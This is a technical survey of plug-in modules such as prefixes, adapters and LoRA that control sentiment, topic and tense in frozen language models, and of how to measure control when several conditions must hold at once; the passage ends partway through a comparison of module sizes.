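# Plug-in modules for controlling frozen language models, and whether control survives as conditions multiply

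## Frozen models, plug-in modules and the two ways conditions multiply

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that aims to make a language model write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a sports topic or the past tense. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song et al., 2023) describes a system with two inputs, a condition and, optionally, an opening for the text. Given the condition "positive sentiment" and the opening "I am always", the system should write something like "I am always happy to see you". The text must also be well written. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example of a reply about growing tomatoes that stays on topic but is ungrammatical: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

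One way to control a language model is to train the whole model for it. Another, which takes less computation, is to leave an existing model's weights unchanged and attach a plug-in module, a small trained component that imposes a condition and that the user can remove later. A single module is fairly simple, but difficulties arise when a system must offer many conditions or make one text satisfy several at once.

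### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In an example from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability and leaves a little for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the process. Control therefore means shifting the probabilities. For a positive review, "delicious" must become more likely than "cold" after "The tacos were".

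Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or activations. Keskar and colleagues' CTRL, for example, has 48 layers and uses 1,280 numbers per token. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

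Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one position in the text to another. For every position, the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In "The tacos were cold and the service was", the final position might put a large weight on "cold", which would make a negative word more likely to come next. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out that later predictions depend on earlier text only through the stored keys and values. A module can supply extra keys and values, alter the hidden states, or change the final probabilities, all without editing the model's own weights.

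### Why freeze the model

The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine everything a model computes, including its queries, keys and values. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Pretraining does this on a large, general collection of text. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as positive reviews, and changes the weights throughout the network.

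Freezing rules that change out. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such modules, gives the idea in one line, with Θ for the pretrained weights, Φ for the module's weights, D for the training data and L for the error on those data:

Φ* = the Φ that minimises L(D; Θ, Φ)

Every prediction uses both sets of weights, but training updates only Φ. Detaching the module therefore restores the original model exactly.

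Fine-tuning a separate model for each condition was unattractive for several reasons, most obviously storage. Fine-tuning produces "an entire new model" for every task, according to *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019). Dathathri and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights, which is small by 2026 standards, but seven fine-tuned copies, one per condition, would still total about 2.4 billion weights. *Pre-train and Plug-in* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also notes that large updated weight files are hard to send over the internet and install on users' machines.

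If a developer instead keeps a single copy and retrains it for each new condition, the network tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. Training on all the tasks together avoids this loss, but it requires all the data at the same time, which is impractical when new tasks keep arriving. Houlsby and colleagues had this case in mind, with the example of a cloud service whose customers bring tasks one after another.

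### From control codes to plug-ins

Researchers were training models for control before the idea of plug-in modules appeared. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a recurrent network, the type of model that transformers later replaced, on sentences from film reviews. Each sentence was labeled for six properties, including sentiment, length and whether the writer was a professional critic, and the network received these labels as an extra input at every word.

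CTRL, a transformer with 1.63 billion parameters, used the same principle. Keskar and colleagues placed a control code before each stretch of training text, usually a marker of where the text came from, so that the model learned the probability of each token given the earlier tokens and the code. Given the opening "A knife" and the horror code, CTRL continued with a scene of screaming and a spider. With the reviews code, it wrote, "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." Users could add further codes, such as a star rating, to narrow the text down.

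Training CTRL was expensive, taking about two weeks on 256 processor cores and 140 gigabytes of text. Dathathri and colleagues noted that its builders also had to choose all of its control codes, more than 50 of them, before training began, so users had no easy way to add another.

Houlsby and colleagues had meanwhile found a way to extend a model without retraining it. Their adapters are small layers inserted into a frozen transformer. Each one compresses the hidden state into a shorter vector and expands it again. At the start of training it has almost no effect, so the network begins from its original behaviour. The idea came from earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues, and *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), a survey, credits Houlsby's group with the first use of adapters for transfer learning in language processing. Their tasks were mainly classification,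 such as sorting news posts by subject, and no one was yet using adapters to control the tone of generated text.

The phrase "plug and play" came over from image generation, where Nguyen and colleagues had in 2017 paired a general image generator with a separate classifier. Dathathri and colleagues applied the same rule of probability to text:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is the desired attribute. The frozen language model supplies the first factor, how plausible the text is. A small classifier supplies the second, how likely the text is to have the attribute. Their system used the classifier to nudge the model's hidden activations during generation, so anyone with a suitable classifier could add a condition to a model that someone else had trained.

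Freezing the shared weights protects stored modules when new ones are added. Houlsby and colleagues called this "perfect memory of previous tasks", which holds because the shared weights never change and the tasks do not interact. The guarantee does not cover two modules attached to the same model at the same time, since each then works on hidden states that the other has altered.

### Stored conditions and active conditions

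Different groups use "attribute", "label", "control code" and "parameter value" for the same thing. This report uses two terms. An aspect is a dimension of the text that can vary, such as sentiment, topic or tense. A condition is one labelled value of an aspect, such as "positive", "sports" or "past". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, treat the values within an aspect as mutually exclusive, so a text can have at most one from each aspect. This is a simplification, since many restaurant reviews praise the food and criticise the service, but it makes it possible to count the possible combinations. The same scheme is still used with large language models, for example in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025).

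"Many conditions" can mean many stored conditions or many active ones. K is the number of stored conditions, which are all those a system can impose, and N is the number of active conditions, which a single text must satisfy at the same time. A system may store many conditions but apply only one to each text, or store a few and apply them all.

Papers often don't distinguish K from N. In *PCAE*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2022) criticize earlier methods as inefficient with "multiple conditions" and evaluate their own on tasks with 2 to 10 of them. Those are values of K, because the user supplies one label from the list at generation. Duan and colleagues train one small plug-in network per condition and also use them one at a time. The 1 to 40 attributes in Elgaar and Amiri's *LingGen* (2024) are values of N, because a single text has to meet all the targets together. These attributes are numerical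 quantities, not labels, so there is no list from which to count K. The 10 in *PCAE* and the 40 in *LingGen* therefore count different things, and they don't show that *LingGen* handles four times as many conditions. *C3TG* (2025) separates the two counts more clearly. It has classifiers for 17 attribute dimensions and switches on only those that a request needs.

*An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), for example, used Yelp restaurant reviews with two sentiments (positive, negative), three cuisines (American, Mexican, Asian) and two tenses (past, present). This gives K = 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 stored conditions. A review can take one value from each aspect, so N is at most 3. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 full combinations, such as "positive, Mexican, past". If users may also leave aspects open, there are 7 possible requests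 with one condition, 16 with two and 12 with three, or 35 in all.

The sum and the product come apart quickly as the system grows.

| System | Stored conditions (K) | Most that can be active (N) | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sentiments, 3 cuisines, 2 tenses | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| The same with a fourth cuisine | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| The first system with a new two-valued aspect, such as short or long | 9 | 4 | 24 |
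| Ficler and Goldberg's six aspects of film reviews | 18 | 6 | 480 |

Some conditions cannot be counted this way. Huang and colleagues also let users require particular keywords, such as "New York", and there is no fixed list of possible keywords.

### Why data for every combination are scarce

Developers usually can't train directly on every combination of conditions, because they lack enough examples labelled for each one. Review collections come with star ratings and news collections come with topics, but few collections have both. The corpus in *MacLaSa* (2023), for example, has only single-aspect labels. Single-aspect data are easier to find, and *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes them as relatively sufficient.

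Software can supply some of the missing labels. Ficler and Goldberg labelled 2.77 million sentences for all six of their aspects, using site metadata for some aspects and crude rules for the rest. They counted a sentence with "I" or "my" as personal, and used word lists to decide whether it was about the plot or the acting. Even so, fewer sentences match as more labels are required. About 412,000 of their training sentences were about the plot, but only 75,421 of these were also in a personal voice, with four aspects still unspecified. Spread evenly over 480 combinations, the whole collection would provide fewer than 5,800 sentences for each.

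Real text does not cover all combinations of topic and tone evenly. Liu and colleagues observe that news about world affairs and business leans negative, because so much of it concerns things like war and inflation. Better labelling cannot correct this imbalance, because a classifier can only find positive articles that already exist. A model trained on such a collection may come to associate the topic with the tone, and control is then worse for rare pairings.

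Developers have responded in two ways, which *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes in its review of methods. Separate training fits each module only to data labelled for its own condition. The restaurant example takes seven modest datasets, and an eighth condition needs one more dataset and one more training run. Joint training fits several modules, or one shared module, on all the conditions together. This lets the components adjust to one another, but a new condition may require retraining the whole set. Zhong and colleagues test systems on datasets with between 8 and 40 combinations, and withhold some combinations from training because developers can seldom collect them all.

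### What can change as conditions multiply

Accuracy is the obvious measure to track as K or N rises. Control accuracy is the share of outputs in which judges or classifiers detect one requested condition, and joint success is the share in which they detect every requested condition. Raising K tests whether a module for "Mexican" works as well in a system with a hundred labels as in one with seven. Raising N tests whether the same module still works when "positive" and "past" are also active.

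Storing more conditions means more data to label, more training and more modules to keep, while having more of them active can increase the computation for every word the system writes. A developer most wants to know whether these requirements grow with the sum, 7 in the restaurant example, or the product, 12.

The remaining question is about interference, the loss of control or text quality that occurs when separately trained modules work together. Interference depends on N, the number of modules active at once, and not on K, the number available. A system with 700 separate modules that attaches one at a time has no interference, though having so many modules may cause other problems. A system with only two modules can have interference when both are active.

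## Measuring control when several conditions must hold at once

Most published scores for texts with several active conditions average how often each condition is met, which is an easier test than requiring all of them at once. According to Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, such averages typically lie between 71% and 92%, whereas *MacLaSa*, which counts a text as a success only if both labels are right, reports 18% to 59%. The systems behind these figures also differ, but the scoring method alone can make extra conditions look harmless or ruinous.

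### How a test works

A test starts with prompts, short openings that the system continues several times under every combination of conditions. Many studies reuse 35 prompts from Dathathri and colleagues, most of them only a few words long. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, which introduced a system that later comparisons call Multi CTG, combined two sentiments with four news topics and required every text to be non-toxic. With five texts for each prompt under each of these eight combinations, the test produced 35 × 8 × 5 = 1,400 texts per system. Zhong and colleagues generated ten texts for each prompt and combination, so their largest dataset, with 40 combinations, required 14,000.

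Few research groups can pay people to read that many texts for every system, so researchers mostly use classifiers to judge them. A classifier is a model trained on labelled text, such as reviews with star ratings, to predict the label of new text. Researchers normally use a separate classifier for each aspect and count a text as a success if the prediction matches the request. Some recent studies instead ask a large language model whether the text matches the request.

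Other scores check that the system has not bought control with bad prose. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A reference model reads a text of n tokens and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower is supposedly better, but a reference model can also find good text surprising. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, measured a mean perplexity of about 12,300 for Falcon 40B, a large model that they controlled by prompting, and 36 for PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues' classifier-guided system, running on the far smaller GPT-2. They preferred a score called SLOR, which makes allowance for rare words by subtracting the log-probability that the text's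 words would have without any context:

SLOR = (ln p(text) − ln p(words without context)) / n

On this scale, where higher is better, Falcon scored 11.2 and PPLM 12.7, a much less dramatic difference.

Human fluency ratings sometimes disagree with perplexity too. In *A Distributional Lens*, raters scored GeDi higher than Contrastive Prefix for fluency (3.08 versus 2.26 out of 5), although GeDi's perplexity was more than twice as high. GeDi steers a frozen model with a smaller language model, and Contrastive Prefix feeds the frozen model trained vectors as if they were earlier text.

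A system can also get low perplexity by repeating itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Papers therefore report Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL had the lowest perplexity but a Distinct-3 of only 8.5%, compared with 89.1% for GeDi. CTRL also had the highest SLOR, so neither fluency measure revealed the repetition.

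Human ratings are expensive and fairly noisy. In *A Distributional Lens*, three evaluators scored each text from 1 to 5 on every attribute and on fluency. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) instead showed raters two texts side by side and asked which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt. Huang and colleagues had raters score sentiment, topic and fluency separately. Mean ratings for each item, like separate classifier scores, don't show how many texts met every condition at once.

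### From separate accuracies to joint success

Suppose that 90% of a system's texts are positive as requested and 90% are in the past tense as requested. The average is 90%, but the share of texts that are both depends on where the failures fall. If a failure on one condition makes a failure on the other neither more nor less likely, the accuracies multiply:

joint success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Here pᵢ is the control accuracy for condition i while all N are active. Two conditions at 0.9 give 0.81, and ten give 0.35.

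Failures need not be independent, but joint success always lies within these bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ min(p₁, …, p_N)

Joint success can be no higher than the success rate on the hardest condition, because a text that meets every condition also meets that one. It reaches this upper bound when every text that fails another condition also fails the hardest one. It falls to the lower bound when no text fails more than one condition, so the failure rates add up.

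| Active conditions (N), each at 0.90 | Average | Lowest possible joint success | Joint success if independent | Highest possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

A system can average 90% success across ten conditions without ever writing a text that meets all ten. If the conditions are independent, it needs about 99% success on each to meet all ten 90% of the time.

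Joint success falls as the number of conditions N rises, even when every module works as well alongside the others as it does alone, so a fall alone is not evidence that the modules interfere with each other. It is fairer to compare joint success with the product of the accuracies that the modules achieve separately.

Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which aspects are included. The prompts in *A Distributional Lens* did not provoke toxic text, so the non-toxicity requirement was easy for every system to meet. PPLM averaged 64.1% on sentiment and topic, and adding its 84.9% for non-toxicity raised the average to 71.0%. The paper also tested a version of Multi CTG without the part of its training that keeps the attributes apart. This version fell to 49.1% on sentiment, which is chance level, and 41.7% on topic, and its perplexity rose to 473. It still averaged 62.3% because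 its text was non-toxic 96.0% of the time.

An average over combinations can hide a poor result on one of them in the same way. Contrastive Prefix averaged 81.3% overall in this test, but when the request was for positive business news, only 41.7% of its texts were about business. Joint success cannot exceed the lowest single accuracy, so at least 58% of those texts failed the request.

### Correcting for chance

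A system that ignores its instructions still gets some of them right. If a test requests each value of an aspect equally often and the classifier must choose exactly one value, such a system scores 1/v, where v is the number of values. This holds even for a system with a strong bias. One that always writes positive text is right whenever the request is "positive", which is half the time. The standard correction rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and perfect control stays at 1:

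corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/v) / (1 − 1/v)

If the system has only one aspect, v equals K, the number of stored conditions. A raw score of 60% then corrects to 0.20 on two sentiments but 0.47 on four topics. The correction also matters when a developer adds labels. If a system's corrected accuracy stays at 0.80 as the list grows from two labels to ten, its raw accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

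If the test requests each combination equally often, the chance level for joint success is one divided by the number of combinations. That is 12.5% for two sentiments and four topics, and 8.3% for the 12 combinations in the restaurant example.

The 1/v baseline does not suit every test. Non-toxicity has only one requested value, so there are no alternatives to guess between. Prompts can also favour one answer. Liu and colleagues sorted their prompts by the sentiment of plain GPT-2's continuations, and the unsteered model wrote positive text 99.08% of the time on the positive set and 50.02% on the neutral set. In cases like these, the frozen model's score without a module is a better baseline.

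### A re-evaluation of twelve systems

Published scores are hard to compare because each paper uses its own prompts and classifier, so Lorandi and Belz re-ran 12 systems in the same test setup. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers in September 2023, narrowed 380 results to eight systems with usable code, trained models and comparable labels, and added PPLM, CTRL and two prompted language models, Falcon 40B and LLaMa2 70B. All 12 systems date from 2019 to 2023.

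Lorandi and Belz ran each system on the same four sets of prompts, more than 7,000 prompts in all, with three random seeds. They treated the code as a black box and aimed to keep the original papers' settings. They used three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic, and averaged the three accuracies in each case. Measuring joint success requires a single sentiment label and a single topic label for each text, so they chose each label by majority vote and counted the text only if both labels matched the request.

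The two-aspect test covered five systems. All figures in the table are percentages. The two prompted models' results are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained an instruction but no examples.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Sentiment × topic | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| LLaMa2 70B, prompted | 87.6 | 55.7 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
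| Falcon 40B, prompted | 67.9 | 40.7 | 54.3 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

For the three best systems, joint success is more than 20 points below the average. Joint success is also within two points of the product in every row, so failures on sentiment had little to do with failures on topic across the whole test, though individual combinations may behave differently. All the systems did worst when the topic was business.

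The order at the top of the table is uncertain. Lorandi and Belz name PPLM as the leader, but their figures put Prior CTG, which steers the model with learned representations of the attributes, two points ahead. The standard deviations are about 1.5 points, so the lead is slight either way. A larger doubt is whether PPLM was tested on all four topics. In the list that matches those topics to each system's own labels, PPLM has an equivalent only for science and technology, generally the easiest topic. If it faced only that topic in the two-aspect test, its 86.6% is not comparable with the other topic scores, and the 12.5% chance level does not apply to it. Correcting for chance reduces the other systems' joint success to 47% for Prior CTG, 41% for LLaMa2 and 19% for Falcon.

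Multi CTG scored 50.1% on sentiment and 24.9% on topic in the re-run, which is what a system would get if it never received the requests. The original paper reported 86.7% and 84.8%. Zhong and colleagues retrained the method on four review datasets and obtained an average accuracy of 85.5% when the training data covered every combination. They also describe Prior CTG, which worked in the re-run, as Multi CTG with a further stage of training. A fault in the re-run is therefore at least as likely an explanation for the low scores as a weak method, and the 12.5% shouldn't count against Multi CTG until someone has ruled out such a fault.

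Lorandi and Belz could match eight of their single-aspect scores with figures from the original papers on the same prompts. Five were lower than the originals. BOLT, which adds trained adjustments to the next-word scores, fell from 80.1% to 64.9% on sentiment, and Prior CTG from 99.7% to 91.6%. The other three were higher. CAT-PAW, a variant of guided decoding, rose the most, from 49.1% to 76.5% on topic. The correlation between old and new scores was only r = 0.31, which is not statistically significant, but with only eight pairs r would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

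The largest discrepancy was for DExperts, which fell from 95.4% to 50.53% on sentiment. It combines the next-word scores z of a frozen model with those of two smaller or equal-sized models, one trained on positive text (z⁺) and one on negative text (z⁻):

new scores = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Lorandi and Belz probably re-ran DExperts with its steering switched off. The settings they list include α = 0, which removes the second term and leaves the plain frozen model, whereas Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. The re-run's score of 50.53% is also almost exactly what unsteered GPT-2 scored on these neutral prompts.

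This one pair strongly affects the headline correlation. Without it, the remaining seven pairs give r = 0.74, just short of significance. The re-evaluation still shows that scores can move by 10 or 20 points when the classifiers and running conditions change, but it is weaker evidence that published results are almost unrelated to reproducible ones. It also shows that a re-run can easily misrepresent someone else's system.

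### When the judge is part of the problem

Two papers that each rely on a single classifier can rank the same systems differently. In the sentiment test, two of Lorandi and Belz's three classifiers scored GeDi above Prior CTG, at 95.0% against 92.8% and 97.6% against 92.8%. The third gave GeDi 81.0% and Prior CTG 92.3%, which put Prior CTG ahead on average. That classifier came from the developers of Prior CTG, but favouritism may not be the reason for the difference. The same classifier also missed 27% of the positive reviews in a standard test set, and GeDi's weaker results were on positive text.

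A subtler bias can arise when the judge and the module are trained on the same data. A module trained on a news collection picks up its style as well as its topics, and a classifier trained on that collection may give higher scores for both. The Lorandi and Belz study of LoRA modules, which are small trained matrices added to a frozen model's weights, checked for this. One topic module was trained on AG News, a set of short news summaries, and another on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia descriptions. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News. The AG News module scored 15.8 points higher than the DBpedia module on average across three frozen models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

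Lorandi and Belz then used a general-purpose language model as the judge. The AG News module kept its lead, and the new scores correlated strongly with the old ones, so they concluded that the classifiers had not distorted the findings. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the lead shrank to 9.5 points. The DBpedia labels also fit news topics poorly (the mapping counts plants as science and technology). This mismatch would handicap the DBpedia module under any judge, so it does not explain why the gap narrowed when the judge changed. Correlation is a poor test for this kind of bias because it can stay high while one system's advantage grows or shrinks.

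Classifier errors matter more as the number of aspects grows. On real restaurant reviews, the classifiers that Zhong and colleagues used for their four-aspect dataset were right 98.7% of the time about sentiment, 88.6% about tense, 78.0% about cuisine and 70.7% about the reviewer's gender. A perfect system that wrote reviews just like the real ones would therefore average 84% across the four aspects. If the classifiers' errors were independent, only 48% of its reviews would be judged correct on all four at once. On a second dataset, with sentiment, tense and grammatical person, the same system would average 99%, and 96% of its reviews would be judged correct on all three. A module can exceed these scores by writing exaggerated text that is easier to classify than real reviews.

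On combinations seen in training, Contrastive Prefix averaged 94.4% on the three-aspect dataset and 67.8% on the four-aspect one. The fourth condition may not explain all of this 27-point difference. The four-aspect dataset's weaker judges could account for about 15 points of it, and cuisine, with five values, is harder to get right by chance than an aspect with two. To isolate the effect of the number of conditions, an experiment would have to keep the same three aspects, add a fourth, and report how accuracy on the original three changes.

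### Reading a claimed result

- Find out whether the figure is joint success or an average. If it is an average and the paper gives the separate accuracies, work out the bounds.
- Look for the score of the frozen model without any module. If the paper omits it and the requests were balanced, use one divided by the number of combinations.
- When a score changes with N, check whether the set of aspects changed as well.
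- Look up what data the judges learned from and how accurate they are on real text, and prefer results that hold under several of them.
- Read the worst combination as well as the mean, and read fluency and diversity together.
- Where a paper reports a rival system at or near chance, compare that figure with the rival's own paper and check the settings before believing it.

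## Choosing and training a module for one condition

A developer who needs only one condition can choose from several kinds of module. Soft prompts and prefixes are trained vectors that the frozen model processes along with the text. Adapters and LoRA add small calculations inside the model's layers. A guide model is a separate classifier or small language model that influences which words the frozen model generates. These modules differ greatly in size and running speed. Training data matters as much as the kind of module, and changing it can shift control accuracy by 15 points even when the kind of module stays the same.

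### A training example

For their 2026 tests of LoRA modules, Lorandi and Belz made training examples out of ordinary labelled texts. They cut each text after its first few words (anywhere from none to five), put the label in front, and treated the rest as the answer to learn. One restaurant review became:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | Sentiment: positive |
| Opening | The sushi is |
| Continuation to learn | great! Not expensive & good quality. |

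During training, the software gives the frozen model the label and the opening, then checks how much probability the model assigns to each token y of the real continuation. The error to reduce is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | label, opening, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For every number in the module, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much L would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers L.

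Because the sentiment label is part of the input, a single module can learn both sentiments and so store two conditions. A developer could instead leave out the label and train only on positive reviews to produce a module that always pushes towards positive text. Soft prompts, prefixes, adapters and LoRA can all learn from either kind of data.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

A transformer starts by looking up an embedding for each token, the vector that represents it. An ordinary instruction such as "write a positive review" therefore puts a few vectors from a fixed table in front of the text. A soft prompt puts vectors there too, but training can give them any values, including ones that match no real word. If X holds the embeddings of the text, one row per token, and P holds p trained rows of the same width d, the model reads

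[P; X]

where the semicolon means that P sits on top of X. The module consists of p × d numbers.

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts for several sizes of Google's T5 language model on eight language-understanding tasks. Most sizes did poorly with only one vector, and the smaller ones were sensitive to the prompt's starting values. The largest, with 11 billion weights, did well with a single vector and matched a fully fine-tuned copy. Using more than 20 vectors helped only marginally at any size.

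People can't read a trained soft prompt as an instruction. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real words closest to each vector, they found clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole made little sense.

A soft prompt sets only the input to the first layer. The frozen weights compute everything that follows from it, which limits what the vectors can do. A prefix gives the developer direct control at every layer by adding trained keys K_P and values V_P to the ones that the layer computes from the text:

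attention(q, [K_P; K], [V_P; V])

The query q at each position then attends to the prefix as it would to earlier text. Since attention weights add up to 1, any attention on the prefix reduces the attention on the text, which matters more when several prefixes are active.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) measured the difference on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million weights. The task was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences. Ten trained vectors at the input scored 62.2, a full prefix 69.7, and full fine-tuning 68.2.

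Training a prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix together with a helper network that expands each row of the matrix into the keys and values for all the layers. After training, they discarded the helper and kept only its output. The trained part can therefore be far larger than the module that remains. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, expanding rows of 512 numbers in a single step would take about 134 million weights, about 26 times as many as a 20-position prefix contains.

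Prefixes did best when data were scarce, beating full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU points on average with 50 to 500 training examples. In this setting, starting from the model's activations for real words worked better than starting from random numbers, even when the word was irrelevant, such as "elephant". Results got slightly worse once prefixes passed the best length, which was about 10 positions for restaurant descriptions and 200 for news summaries. On news summaries, prefixes stayed a little behind full fine-tuning.

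### Adapters and LoRA

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately. Houlsby and colleagues put one adapter after the attention part and another after the feed-forward part. Leaving out small constants called biases, an adapter computes

h′ = h + W_up f(W_down h)

Here h is a vector of d numbers. W_down reduces it to m numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result back to d. The "h +" adds the original vector to the output, so an adapter whose matrices start near zero has almost no effect at first. Training sometimes failed when the starting values were too large.

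The width m controls the size of the adapter. Houlsby and colleagues tried widths of 8, 64 and 256 in a 330-million-weight BERT model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. A width of 8 worked best on the smallest dataset, and 256 worked best on a much larger one. Adapters scored 80.0 on average with the best width for each task and 79.6 with a fixed width of 64, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. According to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*, later work found that one adapter per layer, after the feed-forward part, does about as well as two.

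LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works alongside a frozen weight matrix instead of after it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced the frozen calculation W₀x with

W₀x + (α/r) BAx

The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. The number r is called the rank, and α sets the strength of the module's effect. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the module has no effect at first.

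Restricting the change to a product of two thin matrices, A and B, reduces the number of weights to train. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and so would an unrestricted change to it. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

Such a restricted change can work because adapting a model seems to require changes in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues attached LoRA to the matrices that compute queries and values in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and measured the model's accuracy at turning questions into database queries. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. With LoRA on the query matrices alone, accuracy was only 70.0% even at rank 64, so spreading a small module over more matrices worked better than enlarging it in one place. They did not expect a very low rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of text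 in a language the model had not learned.

LoRA has no nonlinear function between A and B, so the developer can multiply them together and add the result to W₀ before using the model. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the same product removes the condition. An adapter can't be merged this way because it contains a nonlinear function.

QLoRA makes LoRA training possible on smaller hardware by compressing the frozen weights. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, used 4 bits, which can represent only 16 different values. They put these values closer together near zero, where most weights lie, and stored a separate scale for each block of 64 weights. For each calculation, the software converts the frozen weights back to 16 bits and adds the output of a normal 16-bit LoRA module:

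Y = X · restore(W₄) + s · XL₁L₂

W₄ is the compressed matrix, and L₁, L₂ and s correspond to A, B and α/r. This method and a few other memory-saving techniques cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48.

The frozen model took up most of the remaining memory. A model with 7 billion weights needed about 5,000 megabytes, compared with 26 for a typical set of LoRA weights, so there was little reason to keep the modules small. Dettmers and colleagues also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when it was attached to all the linear layers, including the feed-forward ones, and that its rank made no difference.

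Compression introduces rounding errors, and a LoRA module that starts at zero does nothing to correct them. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chose starting values for A and B that bring each compressed layer as close as possible to the original. This improved results most when the weights had only 2 bits each.

### How large the modules are

The counts below are for a simplified model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers throughout, similar in scale to models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

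| Module | Calculation | Trained numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix, 20 positions | 20 × 2 × 4,096 × 32 | 5.2 million |
| LoRA, rank 16, four square matrices per layer | 2 × 16 × 4,096 × 4 × 32 | 16.8 million |
| Two adapters per layer, width 64 | 2 × 64 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 | 33.6 million |

The prefix row has a 2 because each position needs both a key and a value. Hu and colleagues tested a version with one trained vector per position and layer, which would have 2.6 million numbers here. Including biases would raise the adapter total to 33.8 million.

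These totals depend on settings the developer chooses. Rank-1 LoRA on two matrices per layer would have about 524,000 numbers, a tenth as many as the prefix. A single adapter per layer would have 16.8 million, the same as rank-16 LoRA. Real models can also differ from the simplified one. Llama 3 8B, for example, has narrower keys and values, so its prefix would be smaller.

Making a module smaller does not shorten training in proportion, because each training step still has to run the whole frozen model and backpropagate through it. Li and Liang trained about a thousandth as many parameters as full fine-tuning does, but one pass through 22,000 examples still took 0.2 hours instead of 0.3.

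Size is also a poor guide to quality. Hu and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-3 using three tasks: writing database queries, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and summarising chats. The summary scores measure word overlap with human-written summaries.

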